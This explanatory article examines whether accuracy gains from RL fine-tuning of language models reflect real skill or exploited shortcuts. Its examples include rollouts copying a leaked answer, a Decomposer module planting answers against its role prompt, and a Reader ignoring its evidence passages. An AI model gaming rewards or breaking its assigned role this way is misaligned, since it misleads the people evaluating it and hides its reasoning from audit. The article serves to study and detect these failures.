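# Whether accuracy gains from RL fine-tuning reflect real capability or exploited shortcuts, and how to tell

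## What does a rise in final accuracy measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces many answers to a set of tasks, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers report the result as a rise in accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. For example, a model might answer 40% of the questions correctly before RL fine-tuning and 60% after it.

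A rise in final accuracy can have several causes. The model may now solve problems it couldn't before, or training may have strengthened an unintended way of reaching the right answer, such as copying a solution accidentally left in the prompt. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, but a model that relies on copying will fail when the prompt doesn't contain the solution.

### From a scored answer to a changed model

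The base model here means the model as it was just before an RL run. Some base models have already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions. The company DeepSeek started from such a model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It later trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without SFT, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

For each question, the model then writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A checker, the program or model that assigns reward, scores each rollout. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and tokens in low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model writes the next group, and the cycle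 repeats many times. DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions for its mathematics run and sampled 64 rollouts for each.

DeepSeek's mathematics run scored responses with a trained reward model, but many later runs use a fixed rule instead, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the rules covered the answer and the format of the response. According to the same survey, the developers kept neural reward models out to prevent reward hacking, in which training raises the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. A typical rule-based grader, such as the one used for evaluation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest reward of this type: 1 if the two answers are equivalent,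 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on the steps the model wrote to reach it.

The algorithm still has to turn a handful of 0s and 1s into a push on the model's weights. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

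Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Under an outcome reward, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. To limit the size of the change, training gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. Both limits depend on token probabilities, regardless of how the rollout reached its answer.

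### One group of four

Suppose a model has to work out the cost of 18 pencils at 2 dollars per pack of three, and a data preparation error has left the line "key: 12" at the bottom of the prompt. The model writes four rollouts.

| Rollout | What it contains | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works out six packs, multiplies by 2, answers 12 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | Copies 12 from the stray line | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
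| C | Multiplies 18 by 2, answers 36 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | Works out six packs, adds 2, answers 8 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training reinforces the arithmetic in A and the copying in B with the same advantage of +1.

A and B also receive the same advantage under other versions of the formula. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the convention for the standard deviation; dividing the summed squares by three instead of four gives advantages of about ±0.87. Two variants in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which gives ±0.5, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout with the average of the other three, which gives ±0.67.

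Even when A and B have equal advantages, GRPO can favour the copy because its objective divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If A runs to 60 tokens and B to 6, each token of B carries ten times the weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the source of Dr. GRPO, identifies this division as a bias. The copy's advantage also grows when a problem is so hard that only the copying rollout is right. The rewards are then 0, 1, 0, 0, so the copy's advantage rises to about +1.73 and the three attempts at actual reasoning get −0.58 each.

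Rollout D begins exactly as A does, with a correct count of packs, but it gets −1 on every token, including that correct step. Over many rollouts such noise averages out, provided that good steps lead to right answers more often than bad ones do. But averaging can also favor copying over reasoning. Say half the rollouts reason and are right 60% of the time, while the other half copy and are always right. The average reward is 0.8. Reasoning rollouts average 0.2 below that and copying rollouts 0.2 above it, so over many groups the model shifts from reasoning to copying. Accuracy on these prompts climbs from 80% towards 100% without any improvement in the model's arithmetic.

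Scoring each reasoning step could break the tie. *DeepSeekMath* also tested this method, which it calls process supervision. A second model scores the steps, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from that token onward. The copying rollout would then score lower if the second model treated copying as a fault.

### Accuracy, process quality and pass@k

Terminal accuracy is the share of tasks with a correct final answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Process quality covers how sound the steps before the answer are, whether the answer uses them, and whether they follow the intended route. Rollout B counts as a success by terminal accuracy but has almost no steps to judge.

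Accuracy also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly k attempts per question gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and computed, for each question,

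pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

If a model attempts a question 10 times (n = 10) and gets 3 right (c = 3), the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections of five attempts contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 0.83 here, is biased.

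Codex-S, a model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on correct Python functions without RL, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts. It could therefore solve many problems that it usually got wrong. Suppose RL raises the number of correct attempts at the question above from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. Its pass@1 triples from 0.30 to 0.90, but its pass@5 rises only from 0.92 to 1. Researchers disagree about whether RL does more than make models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Like plain accuracy, pass@k also counts copied answers as correct, whatever the value of k.

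### Shortcuts before language-model RL

Machine learning researchers knew before RLVR that a model's score could misrepresent its ability. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups cases from image recognition, language processing and game playing as shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

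One of their cases is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary held-out test cannot expose such a rule, because the test scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans. In the equivalent RL case, an algorithm learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

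The hospital cue predicted pneumonia in the training data, so a classifier trained to minimise error there would tend to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a case that is harder to anticipate in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that changing just the random seed could produce models that matched on the usual test but differed on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe one behaviour. If the same holds for RL fine-tuning, a clean result from one run is weak evidence about the next, even if both use the same recipe and reach the same accuracy.

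*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The outcome-trained model generated 96 solutions per problem and was trained further on those with the right final answer. The imitation-trained model learned from solutions that people had written. The two had similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitation-trained one. Human annotators then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. They found a major mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's.

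These error rates are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to the reasoning, and 31.7% if one objection was enough. The starting point also seems to have mattered. When Uesato and colleagues ran the same outcome-based training on a model that had already been trained to imitate human solutions, the rate of faulty reasoning was 12.1%, barely above that model's rate before the outcome-based training. So models with nearly equal accuracy can differ considerably in how often their reasoning is faulty, but the outcome reward may not be the only cause.

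### When is a gain genuine?

In RL fine-tuning, a shortcut is a way to earn reward without using the ability the task was meant to exercise. A genuine gain is the part of an accuracy gain that remains when the shortcut is unavailable. In the pencil example, an evaluator would delete the stray line from every prompt and retest the base model and the trained model. If both get 60% right, none of the 20-point rise was genuine. If the base model gets 60% and the trained model gets 65%, five points of the rise were genuine.

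Accuracy data cannot settle what counts as a shortcut, so someone still has to decide. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose a system that answers questions from retrieved passages starts answering from memory after RL. For a firm whose documents change every week, this is a shortcut, because the answers go stale while the score on the old benchmark stays high. In a general-knowledge quiz with no documents, recalling facts is the skill under test. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, argue that whether such a system should trust the passage or its memory when they disagree is a decision about deployment.

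The same goes for tools. *DeepSeekMath* reports one set of results for written reasoning alone and another for reasoning with programs. Neither is the "true" score, because whether to allow tools depends on which ability we want to measure.

Two evaluators can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a gain was genuine. They can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down, before they run any tests, how the model is supposed to reach its answers and under what conditions the gain has to hold.

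### Where a gain can come from

A rise in terminal accuracy can come from any of these sources, or from several at once:

- One model in a pipeline does a job that belonged to another, which Cao and colleagues call role drift.
- The model writes out reasoning that its answer does not depend on.
- The final answer is right although some of the steps before it are wrong.
- The model recalls test questions or answers from its earlier training data (contamination).
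- The output satisfies the checker without solving the task.
- The model puts its answer where the checker looks for it, or finishes before it runs out of tokens.
- The model gives more reliably an answer that it could already reach now and then.
- The model solves tasks that it could not solve before, even with many attempts.

Accuracy gains from better formatting and shorter responses are hard to classify. A grader that reads only the boxed answer marks a correct answer outside the box as wrong, and a response that reaches the token limit is cut off before it gives an answer. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which trains models on those two features without any reference answers, gave the models it compared a budget of about 3,000 tokens per response. Under a cap like that, a model can gain accuracy just by learning to be brief. Such gains are a real improvement for a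 product that must return short, machine-readable answers, but they are weak evidence of better mathematics.

The sources are also easy to confuse with one another. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat inflated benchmark scores and exploited rewards as related failures of measurement, in which a score stops reflecting what it stands for once people select or train on it. They warn that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. A large accuracy gain on an old benchmark with little gain on fresh questions suggests contamination, but an exploit that worked only on the old benchmark's checker would produce the same pattern.

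## Can one module of a pipeline raise accuracy by doing another's job?

Some systems, called pipelines, divide a task among several language models, or modules, and assign each its job in a prompt. One module might plan the work while another carries out each step, or one might search for documents while another answers from them. If RL fine-tuning rewards the pipeline only for a correct final answer, a module can earn reward by doing another module's job or by ignoring what another module passes to it. Cao and colleagues looked for this role drift in two question-answering pipelines, both built from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models.

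| | Decomposer and Solver | Retrieval and Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Intended division of labour | The Decomposer splits a question into sub-questions, and the Solver answers them in order | One model writes a search query, a fixed search program fetches a passage, and the Reader answers yes or no from it |
| Model size (billions of parameters) | Decomposer 7, Solver 0.5 | Query writer 3, Reader 3 |
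| Dataset | MuSiQue-Ans, whose questions need several steps | Yes/no questions from HotpotQA |
| SFT before RL | None | 3 epochs |
| Rollouts per question | 4 | 8 |
| Test questions | 200 | 176 |

In both pipelines, the reward depended only on the final answer. Cao and colleagues ran RL for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. They used REINFORCE with a group baseline, which compares each rollout with the others for the same question, much as GRPO does.

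### Planting answers for a weaker Solver

The Decomposer's prompt gives an example. To find the population of the country where Mount Everest is located, the Decomposer should first ask which country that is and then ask for "the population of #1", where #1 stands for the Solver's first answer. The prompt forbids asking for the population of Nepal, because identifying the country is the Solver's job.

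The Decomposer can easily break this rule. It receives the supporting passages along with the question, and it is 14 times the size of the Solver. Suppose it writes four rollouts for one question. In three of them, the sub-questions are abstract, as the prompt requires, and the Solver gets them wrong. In the fourth, the Decomposer names the answer and the Solver copies it. Only the fourth earns reward, so training makes planting answers more likely and proper decomposition less likely, as with the copied answer in the pencil example.

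Cao and colleagues deliberately chose this mismatch. Developers often pair a capable planner with a cheaper model to execute the steps, and the gap in ability increases the pressure to drift. The experiment is therefore good evidence about very unequal pairings but weaker evidence about balanced ones, because a stronger Solver would earn more reward from abstract sub-questions, so the Decomposer would gain less by planting.

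During training, accuracy in this pipeline rose from about 24% to 55%, and the share of sub-questions that contain the name of a correct answer (the insertion rate) rose from 0.14 to 0.60. When Cao and colleagues added Role Anchor, a penalty for departing from the assigned role, the insertion rate stayed near 0.14 and 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

After epoch 4, the insertion rate tripled within a single epoch, and in every seed it ended two to five times as high as it started. It may have risen so suddenly because training can reinforce planting only when some rollout in the group contains a planted answer, and each success makes planted answers more common in later groups. Accuracy climbed steadily throughout, so the change could not be seen from accuracy alone. A developer who read the sub-questions at epoch 4 and then stopped checking would have missed most of the increase.

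A large model might also plant answers from memory instead of taking them from the passages. Cao and colleagues tested this by removing the passages. Accuracy fell to 5% in the drifted pipeline and 8% in the one trained with the penalty, so both depended on the passages. The drifted Decomposer was copying answers from the passages into its sub-questions. The test rules out memory as the explanation, but it can't distinguish the two pipelines because accuracy drops sharply in both. To detect the drift, an evaluator has to examine what the modules pass to each other.

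The insertion rate is a rough measure. In Cao and colleagues' example, the user asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer identified Imperial's county and wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into its second and third sub-questions, but the Solver still had to find the neighbouring county. Cao and colleagues list both counties as target entities, so the rate seems to count intermediate answers as well as final ones. A name match can also pick up an entity mentioned in the user's question. The rise from 0.14 is therefore more informative than the level of 0.60.

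The 7B model was already planting answers before RL. It inserted them into 13% of sub-questions with its role prompt, which warned against doing so, and into 21% with a neutral prompt that omitted the warning. RL therefore amplified a behavior that the role prompt had only partly suppressed.

*GRASP* (2026), a study of planning systems that does not examine RL, found similar leaks. It counts a plan as leaking if the final answer appears anywhere in it. On a set of logic puzzles, a rival system, PlanGEN, produced 145 leaking plans, and enforcing a rule against them cut its accuracy to 27.1%. The study's own system produced 31, and its accuracy stayed at 55.7% under the same rule. On three sets of science problems, each system leaked at most seven times, so the frequency of leaks depends heavily on the task.

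*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests how well a main agent writes prompts for its subagents, including whether it keeps each agent's information separate. Even GPT-5.5 had an overall leakage rate of 49.1%, and several other models exceeded 80%. One risk the paper describes is that the main agent gives private tests to the coding agent, which can then write code to pass them instead of solving the problem. These results concern prompting, but they suggest that prompts alone don't reliably keep modules separate, even when no reward encourages them to share information.

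### Swapping the Reader's passage

In the retrieval pipeline, the Reader can answer from the retrieved passage or from what it learned in earlier training. The search program sometimes fetches the wrong passage, so relying on earlier training can be more reliable. The reward is the same whichever source the Reader uses.

Cao and colleagues changed the passages to find out whether the Reader was using them or its memory. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that follows them should answer no. If it still answers yes, it is probably relying on memory. Evidence-following accuracy is the share of such questions on which the Reader gives the answer that the altered passages support.

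This measure started at 0.86. Cao and colleagues report its level after RL as 0.54 in their text and 0.589 in their table, which averages three seeds at epoch 9. The comparisons below use 0.589 because it is explicitly an average over all the main runs. Chance is 0.506, which they describe as the score of a Reader that ignores the passages. That corresponds to 89 correct answers on the 176 test questions, so it is probably what a Reader would score by giving the same answer every time.

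A Reader that answered every question from accurate memory would score near zero, not near chance, because the remembered answer is wrong once the passage has changed. A score of 0.589 would mean that the Reader followed the passage on 59% of questions if it recalled the truth on the rest, but on only about 17% if it guessed on the rest. Under either assumption, the Reader followed the passage much less often than at the start of RL, but the two assumptions imply different amounts of reliance on memory.

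The random-passage probe gives the Reader an unrelated passage. A Reader that relies on evidence should decline to answer, which counts as incorrect, so lower accuracy is better. The Reader trained with the penalty got 3.0% right and the drifted Reader 18.7%, so the drifted Reader was answering some questions without evidence. However, its accuracy rose to 44.7% with retrieved passages, so it was still using them to some extent.

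The Reader's scores before SFT make it less clear that RL taught it something new. Under the role prompt, the same 3B model then had an evidence-following score of 0.659 and a random-passage accuracy of 20.5%. SFT seems to have taught it to follow passages much more closely, and RL seems to have reversed that. The Reader changed gradually, unlike the Decomposer, which changed suddenly.

The size of the drift is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the run without a penalty scored 0.75 on evidence-following and 34% on accuracy, while the main runs without a penalty averaged 0.589 and 44.7%. D'Amour and colleagues warned about this kind of variation between runs. In the main runs, the drifted Reader still scored much lower on evidence-following than the Reader trained with the penalty (0.589 against 0.869, a difference of about 49 of the 176 questions). Their accuracy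 differed by 6.7 points, or only about 12 questions.

### What a drifted pipeline loses

The clearest loss is in the drifted Reader's ability to keep up with changing documents. Cao and colleagues use the swapped-passage score to estimate accuracy after the documents change. By that estimate, the drifted Reader would be right 59% of the time and the Reader trained with the penalty 87%. The estimate assumes that the search program finds the new document, since the probe gives the Reader the altered passage directly.

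The other pipeline loses its division of labour. A developer might want a large model to split up a question so that several cheap models can work on the parts at once. If the large model has already answered the question, there is little work left for the others. The developer also can't be confident that a different Solver would work, because the old one succeeded largely by copying. These problems follow from the design, but Cao and colleagues did not time parallel Solvers or try out a replacement.

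The intermediate steps also become harder to audit. In a proper run on the Everest question, the Solver names Nepal, and a reviewer can check that step against the passages. If the Decomposer writes Nepal into the sub-question instead, the record doesn't show how the pipeline arrived at Nepal. A reviewer then has less evidence to explain the final answer, even if the answer is right.

Many users, though, only need a correct answer. On the test questions, the pipeline with the drifted Decomposer was right 55% of the time, and the pipeline trained with the penalty was right 29.7% of the time. Someone who asks about stable facts and never reads the sub-questions could reasonably choose the drifted pipeline. On this view, the division of labour was only the designer's guess about how to get good answers, and RL training produced a better method. If so, it may make sense to remove the Solver and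 let the 7B model answer directly.

The swapped-passage probe measures whether the Reader's answer follows the passage, not whether it is true. Mount Diablo is in California, so the drifted Reader's "yes" is true, but the probe marks it as an error. A Reader that scores perfectly on this probe would also repeat any mistake in the documents.

Accepting drift is therefore most defensible when neither the facts nor the modules will change and nobody needs to inspect the steps.

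### When component measures support the gain

Tests of individual modules can also show that a module has improved at its assigned job. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that generates an image, examines it for mistakes and revises it, up to three times. One part of the model writes the diagnosis and an editing instruction, and another renders the new image. During training, a separate checker scored each image, and the reward combined the final image's score with bonuses for revisions that improved the image and penalties for those that made it worse.

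RL raised the model's score from 72 after SFT to 84 on GenEval, which tests whether images match prompts such as "a clock below a tv". Most of the gain came from revision, the skill that Fan and colleagues wanted to train. RL could also have raised the final score by improving the first images, but those scored 70 before RL and 73 after it, and a paired comparison found no significant difference.

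Their training records show the same thing. Over 1,000 updates, the share of edits that repaired an incorrect image rose from 11% to 38%, and damage to images that were correct at the start fell from 20% to 10%.

The held-out test supports the improvement in repairs but not the fall in damage. After SFT, the model repaired 35 of 170 incorrect first images (20.6%) and spoiled 25 of 383 correct ones (6.5%). After RL, it repaired 100 of 154 (64.9%) and spoiled 35 of 399 (8.8%). These rates are measured after all of an image's revisions, so they can't be compared directly with the repairs per edit during training.

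The extra damage is probably related to how often the model edited. After SFT, it made an average of 1.65 edits per image and could stop when it judged the image correct. After RL, it made three edits every time, and accuracy on prompts that ask for a single object fell from 100% to 95%. The model became much better at repairing images, but it effectively no longer decided when to stop. The reward may explain this change, because it penalised stopping too early and gave extra credit for improvement over several edits.

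Extra editing alone doesn't account for the gain. When Fan and colleagues forced the SFT model to make three edits, its score stayed at 72. They also trained the image renderer by itself with RL, generated four images per prompt with it and had a model choose the best. That reached 80, still below 84.

To test whether the written instructions were responsible, they kept the flawed image, the renderer and the random noise the same and changed only the instruction. Repairs succeeded 21.4% of the time with the SFT model's instructions, 27.6% with a rule-written instruction that listed every requirement, and 48.4% with the RL model's instructions. The part that writes instructions had therefore become better at its own job. In both this model and the Decomposer pipeline, RL made the text from an earlier step more useful to a later one. This counts as drift only for the Decomposer, because its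 prompt told it to leave the answers out.

The improvement also carried over to three benchmarks that Fan and colleagues didn't use in RL training, with gains over SFT of 11.0, 4.6 and 3.5 points. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned the quirks of the GenEval checker. Early in RL, the model could already repair most of the incorrect training images if given enough attempts. A single attempt fixed 23% of them, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 78%. By the second half of training, a single attempt succeeded 70% of the time.

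### Equal reward with different diagnostic success

A single model can also have several jobs, and the total reward doesn't show how well it does each one. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to act as a doctor in simulated consultations based on published rare-disease cases. The model interviews a patient, orders tests, consults specialists and then gives a diagnosis or defers to a human. In some cases the system returns the wrong image, such as a scan of another body part, and the model is supposed to notice.

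The reward covers all of these jobs. Spotting a wrong image earns up to 0.90, and deferring on a case set aside as too hard earns up to 0.45. A correct diagnosis earns 1 if the model obtained all of the specialists' reports on the patient's images, 0.55 if it obtained a quarter of them, and 0.10 if it obtained none. Unlike the reward in the two question-answering pipelines, this one is lower when the model skips the intended route.

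Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO, which gives credit for the consultation as a whole, with GiGPO, which also compares individual decisions made at similar stages of different consultations. Over the last 40 of 256 training updates, the two methods earned almost the same average reward, 0.318 for GRPO and 0.317 for GiGPO. Yet the GiGPO model diagnosed 28.0% of its diagnostic cases correctly and the GRPO model 22.6%. The GRPO model did better on cases with a wrong image (80.2% against 76.0%), which partly offset the difference. Judged by reward alone, the two models would have seemed equally good.

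These percentages come from training cases that each method's sampler selected separately, so the models weren't measured on the same set. On 2,500 held-out cases, the gap in diagnostic accuracy was smaller, with GiGPO at 37.1% and GRPO at 34.5% (standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points across repeated evaluations). GiGPO probably produces somewhat better diagnoses, but the training figures exaggerate its advantage.

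RL with GiGPO made the SFT model better at diagnosis but worse at detecting incorrect images. Held-out diagnostic accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. The model also became more thorough, obtaining 73.2% of the available test findings, up from 57.1%. But it caught only 52.6% of images that showed the wrong body part, down from 73.3%, and 82.2% of images of the wrong type, down from 92.2%. It also raised fewer false alarms on correct images (2.2%, down from 3.9%), so it may have become less likely to flag any image. The exact size of the decline in detection is uncertain because the models chose their own tests and so saw different images.

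## How much of a gain was a shortcut if blocking it lowers accuracy?

The Decomposer pipeline gained about 31 points of accuracy during RL while its Decomposer planted more and more answers. The planting may have caused the gain, but the pipeline could also have improved at honest decomposition over the same ten epochs. A diagnostic ablation tests for a causal link by repeating the training, or only the final test, with one route to the answer blocked.

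The calculation for training needs three accuracies: the base model's, the accuracy after ordinary RL (the free run), and the accuracy after RL with the route blocked (the blocked run). The free gain and the blocked gain are the two rises above the base, and

share lost = (free gain − blocked gain) / free gain

If ordinary RL raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and RL with the shortcut blocked raises it only to 50%, the share of the gain lost is (20 − 10)/20, or 50%. The share exceeds 100% if the blocked run ends below the base model, and it is negative if blocking raises accuracy. When the gain from ordinary RL is small, a few test questions can change the share a lot.

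The share of the gain lost when the shortcut is blocked equals the share that came from the shortcut only if blocking leaves the amount of genuine learning unchanged. Suppose the unblocked run gains s points from the shortcut and g genuine points, while the blocked run gains g′ genuine points and nothing from the shortcut. The share lost is then (s + g − g′)/(s + g), which equals the shortcut's true share, s/(s + g), only if g′ = g.

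### How Role Anchor blocks planting

Cao and colleagues blocked planting during training with their penalty, Role Anchor. The penalty doesn't search for planted answers. It measures how much the role prompt changes a module's predictions and discourages RL from altering that effect. The comparison is with the neutral prompt, which for the Decomposer omits the warning against planting. At each position in the text, the role prompt's effect on a candidate token v is

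u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

where p is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely.

The next step, mean-centering, subtracts the average of u over the candidates from each value. The candidates are the five most probable tokens under the current model. A frozen copy of the pre-RL model supplies reference values for the same tokens, and the penalty is the average squared difference over candidates and positions:

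penalty = average of (centred u now − centred u before RL)²

Training then maximises reward − λ × penalty. A larger λ holds the role prompt's effect closer to what it was before RL.

Suppose the Decomposer has written "What is the population of" and has three candidates for the next token: "#1", "Nepal" and "the". Before RL, their probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 under the neutral prompt and 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 under the role prompt. The log-ratios are 0.56, −1.39 and 0. Their mean is −0.28, so the centred values are 0.84, −1.11 and 0.28. The table gives the penalty for four changes RL might make to these invented numbers, with the tokens in the same order.

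| Change during RL | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Centred values | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.84, −1.11, 0.28 | 0 |
| The role prompt loses its effect | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Planting falls under both prompts | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.81, 0.04, 0.15 | 0.84, −1.11, 0.28 | 0 |
| The role prompt gains a stronger effect | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 1.84, −1.96, 0.12 | 0.59 |
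| Planting rises under both prompts | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.62, 0.14 | 0.84, −1.11, 0.28 | 0 |

The penalty works as intended when the role prompt loses its effect. It is centred so that the model can also plant less under both prompts without being penalised. When the model does so, all three log-ratios fall by 0.26 because probabilities must sum to 1, and an uncentred penalty would be 0.07 for this harmless change. Cao and colleagues show more generally that an uncentred penalty would hinder improvements in the module's default behaviour.

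But the penalty can also apply to behavior that isn't a shortcut. A Decomposer that follows its role prompt more strictly than before receives a penalty of 0.59, almost as much as one that ignores it. Cao and colleagues accept this because they think training should rarely make a role prompt much more influential than its designer intended. The penalty can also miss a shortcut. In the last row, the Decomposer now writes "Nepal" 62% of the time under its role prompt but receives no penalty, because the gap between the two prompts is unchanged.

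An evaluator therefore has to check separately that the penalty blocked the shortcut. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the insertion rate stayed near its pre-RL level, so "blocked" here means that the Decomposer still planted, but no more than it did before RL.

### The 86% result

The Decomposer pipeline gained 0.310 in the free run and 0.057 with the penalty. The share lost is (0.310 − 0.057)/0.310, or 82%.

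Cao and colleagues report 86% ± 19% across their three seeds. The two figures probably differ because one is the average of each seed's share and the other is calculated from the average gains. Suppose one run gains 20 points with the shortcut unblocked and 0 with it blocked, and another gains 40 unblocked and 12 blocked. The shares lost are 100% and 70%, which average 85%, but the combined gains give (60 − 12)/60, or 80%.

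The uncertainty matters more than the gap between 82% and 86%. If the 19 points are a standard deviation over three seeds, a conventional 95% interval for the average runs from about 39% to well over 100%. The blocked gain of 0.057 is only about 11 of the 200 test questions. The result is good evidence that the penalty removed a large part of the gain, but it doesn't establish that the share was 86%.

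In the same paper, Cao and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ to see how it affected accuracy and planting, and the pipeline reached 35% accuracy at λ = 1.00. If this run started from the same 24.0% as the main runs and had the same free gain, the share lost is (0.310 − 0.110)/0.310, or 65%, compared with 82% in the main runs. The main runs also used λ = 1.00, so penalty strength can't explain the difference. Variation between runs is a more likely reason.

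The strength of the penalty also matters. Accuracy was lower for λ between 0.10 and 0.50 than at 1.00, even though the Decomposer planted more answers at the lower values. If the penalty only removed planted answers, accuracy should have kept falling as planting fell. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty forced the Decomposer to find a legitimate way of decomposing questions, which it didn't fully adopt under weaker penalties. The recovery at 1.00 could also be noise.

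The Reader lost less accuracy. With λ = 0.05, the retrieval pipeline ended at 38.0% instead of 44.7%, and Cao and colleagues conclude that most of its gain survived. The share lost is 6.7 points divided by the gain from unconstrained RL, so it depends on the accuracy before RL, which is missing from their main table. Less than half of the gain was lost only if the pipeline's accuracy before RL was below about 31%.

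It is unclear whether blocking the shortcut helps or hurts the Reader, because the answer depends on the baseline. In the comparison of penalty strengths, accuracy was 34% without a penalty and 41% with a mild penalty of λ = 0.02, so the share lost is negative. Cao and colleagues attribute the increase to the Reader's memory being a noisier source than the passages, which meant that a slight push towards the passages helped. But measured against the 44.7% of the main runs, 41% would be a loss of 3.7 points.

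### What else might the penalty have blocked?

Cao and colleagues use the lost accuracy to measure how much the improvement depended on breaking the role. That interpretation is correct only if the penalty doesn't reduce genuine learning. If the penalty also suppressed 5 points of genuine improvement, then 10.7 points of the gain from training without it were genuine, and the shortcut accounted for 65% of that gain, not 82%.

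Subtracting the blocked gain from the free gain could also understate the shortcut's contribution. Once planting earns reward, most of the rewarded rollouts contain planted answers, so training does little to improve the Decomposer's abstract sub-questions. The free run may have learned no honest decomposition at all. In that case its whole gain came from planting, and the 5.7 points in the blocked run measure a skill that only the blocked run acquired. Cao and colleagues similarly explain the recovery at λ = 1.00 by saying that the penalty changes what the Decomposer learns. If they are right, the blocked gain isn't part of the free gain, and subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the shortcut.

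Blocking can also slow training down. Cao and colleagues compare the runs after the same number of epochs, so a penalised pipeline that was still improving would look as if it had lost its gain for good. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training speed can vary. In one pipeline whose modules all shared a single set of trained weights, changing only how much each module's output counted in the update cut the time to reach 90% of the runs' common gain from 281 training steps to 136. Tracking accuracy over time until the blocked run levels off gives better evidence than comparing the runs once at a fixed step.

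Two points still support Cao and colleagues. The Solver was so weak that accuracy probably had little room to improve without the shortcut. The penalised Reader also improved on its pre-RL accuracy, so the penalty doesn't stop all learning, though this is only weak evidence about the Decomposer, whose λ was 20 times as large.

### Did the penalty redirect training or suppress it?

Cao and colleagues also looked for an answer in the weights. RL trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each module and left the original model fixed. They recorded how each adapter changed in each epoch and computed the cosine similarity between consecutive changes. A value of 1 means two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

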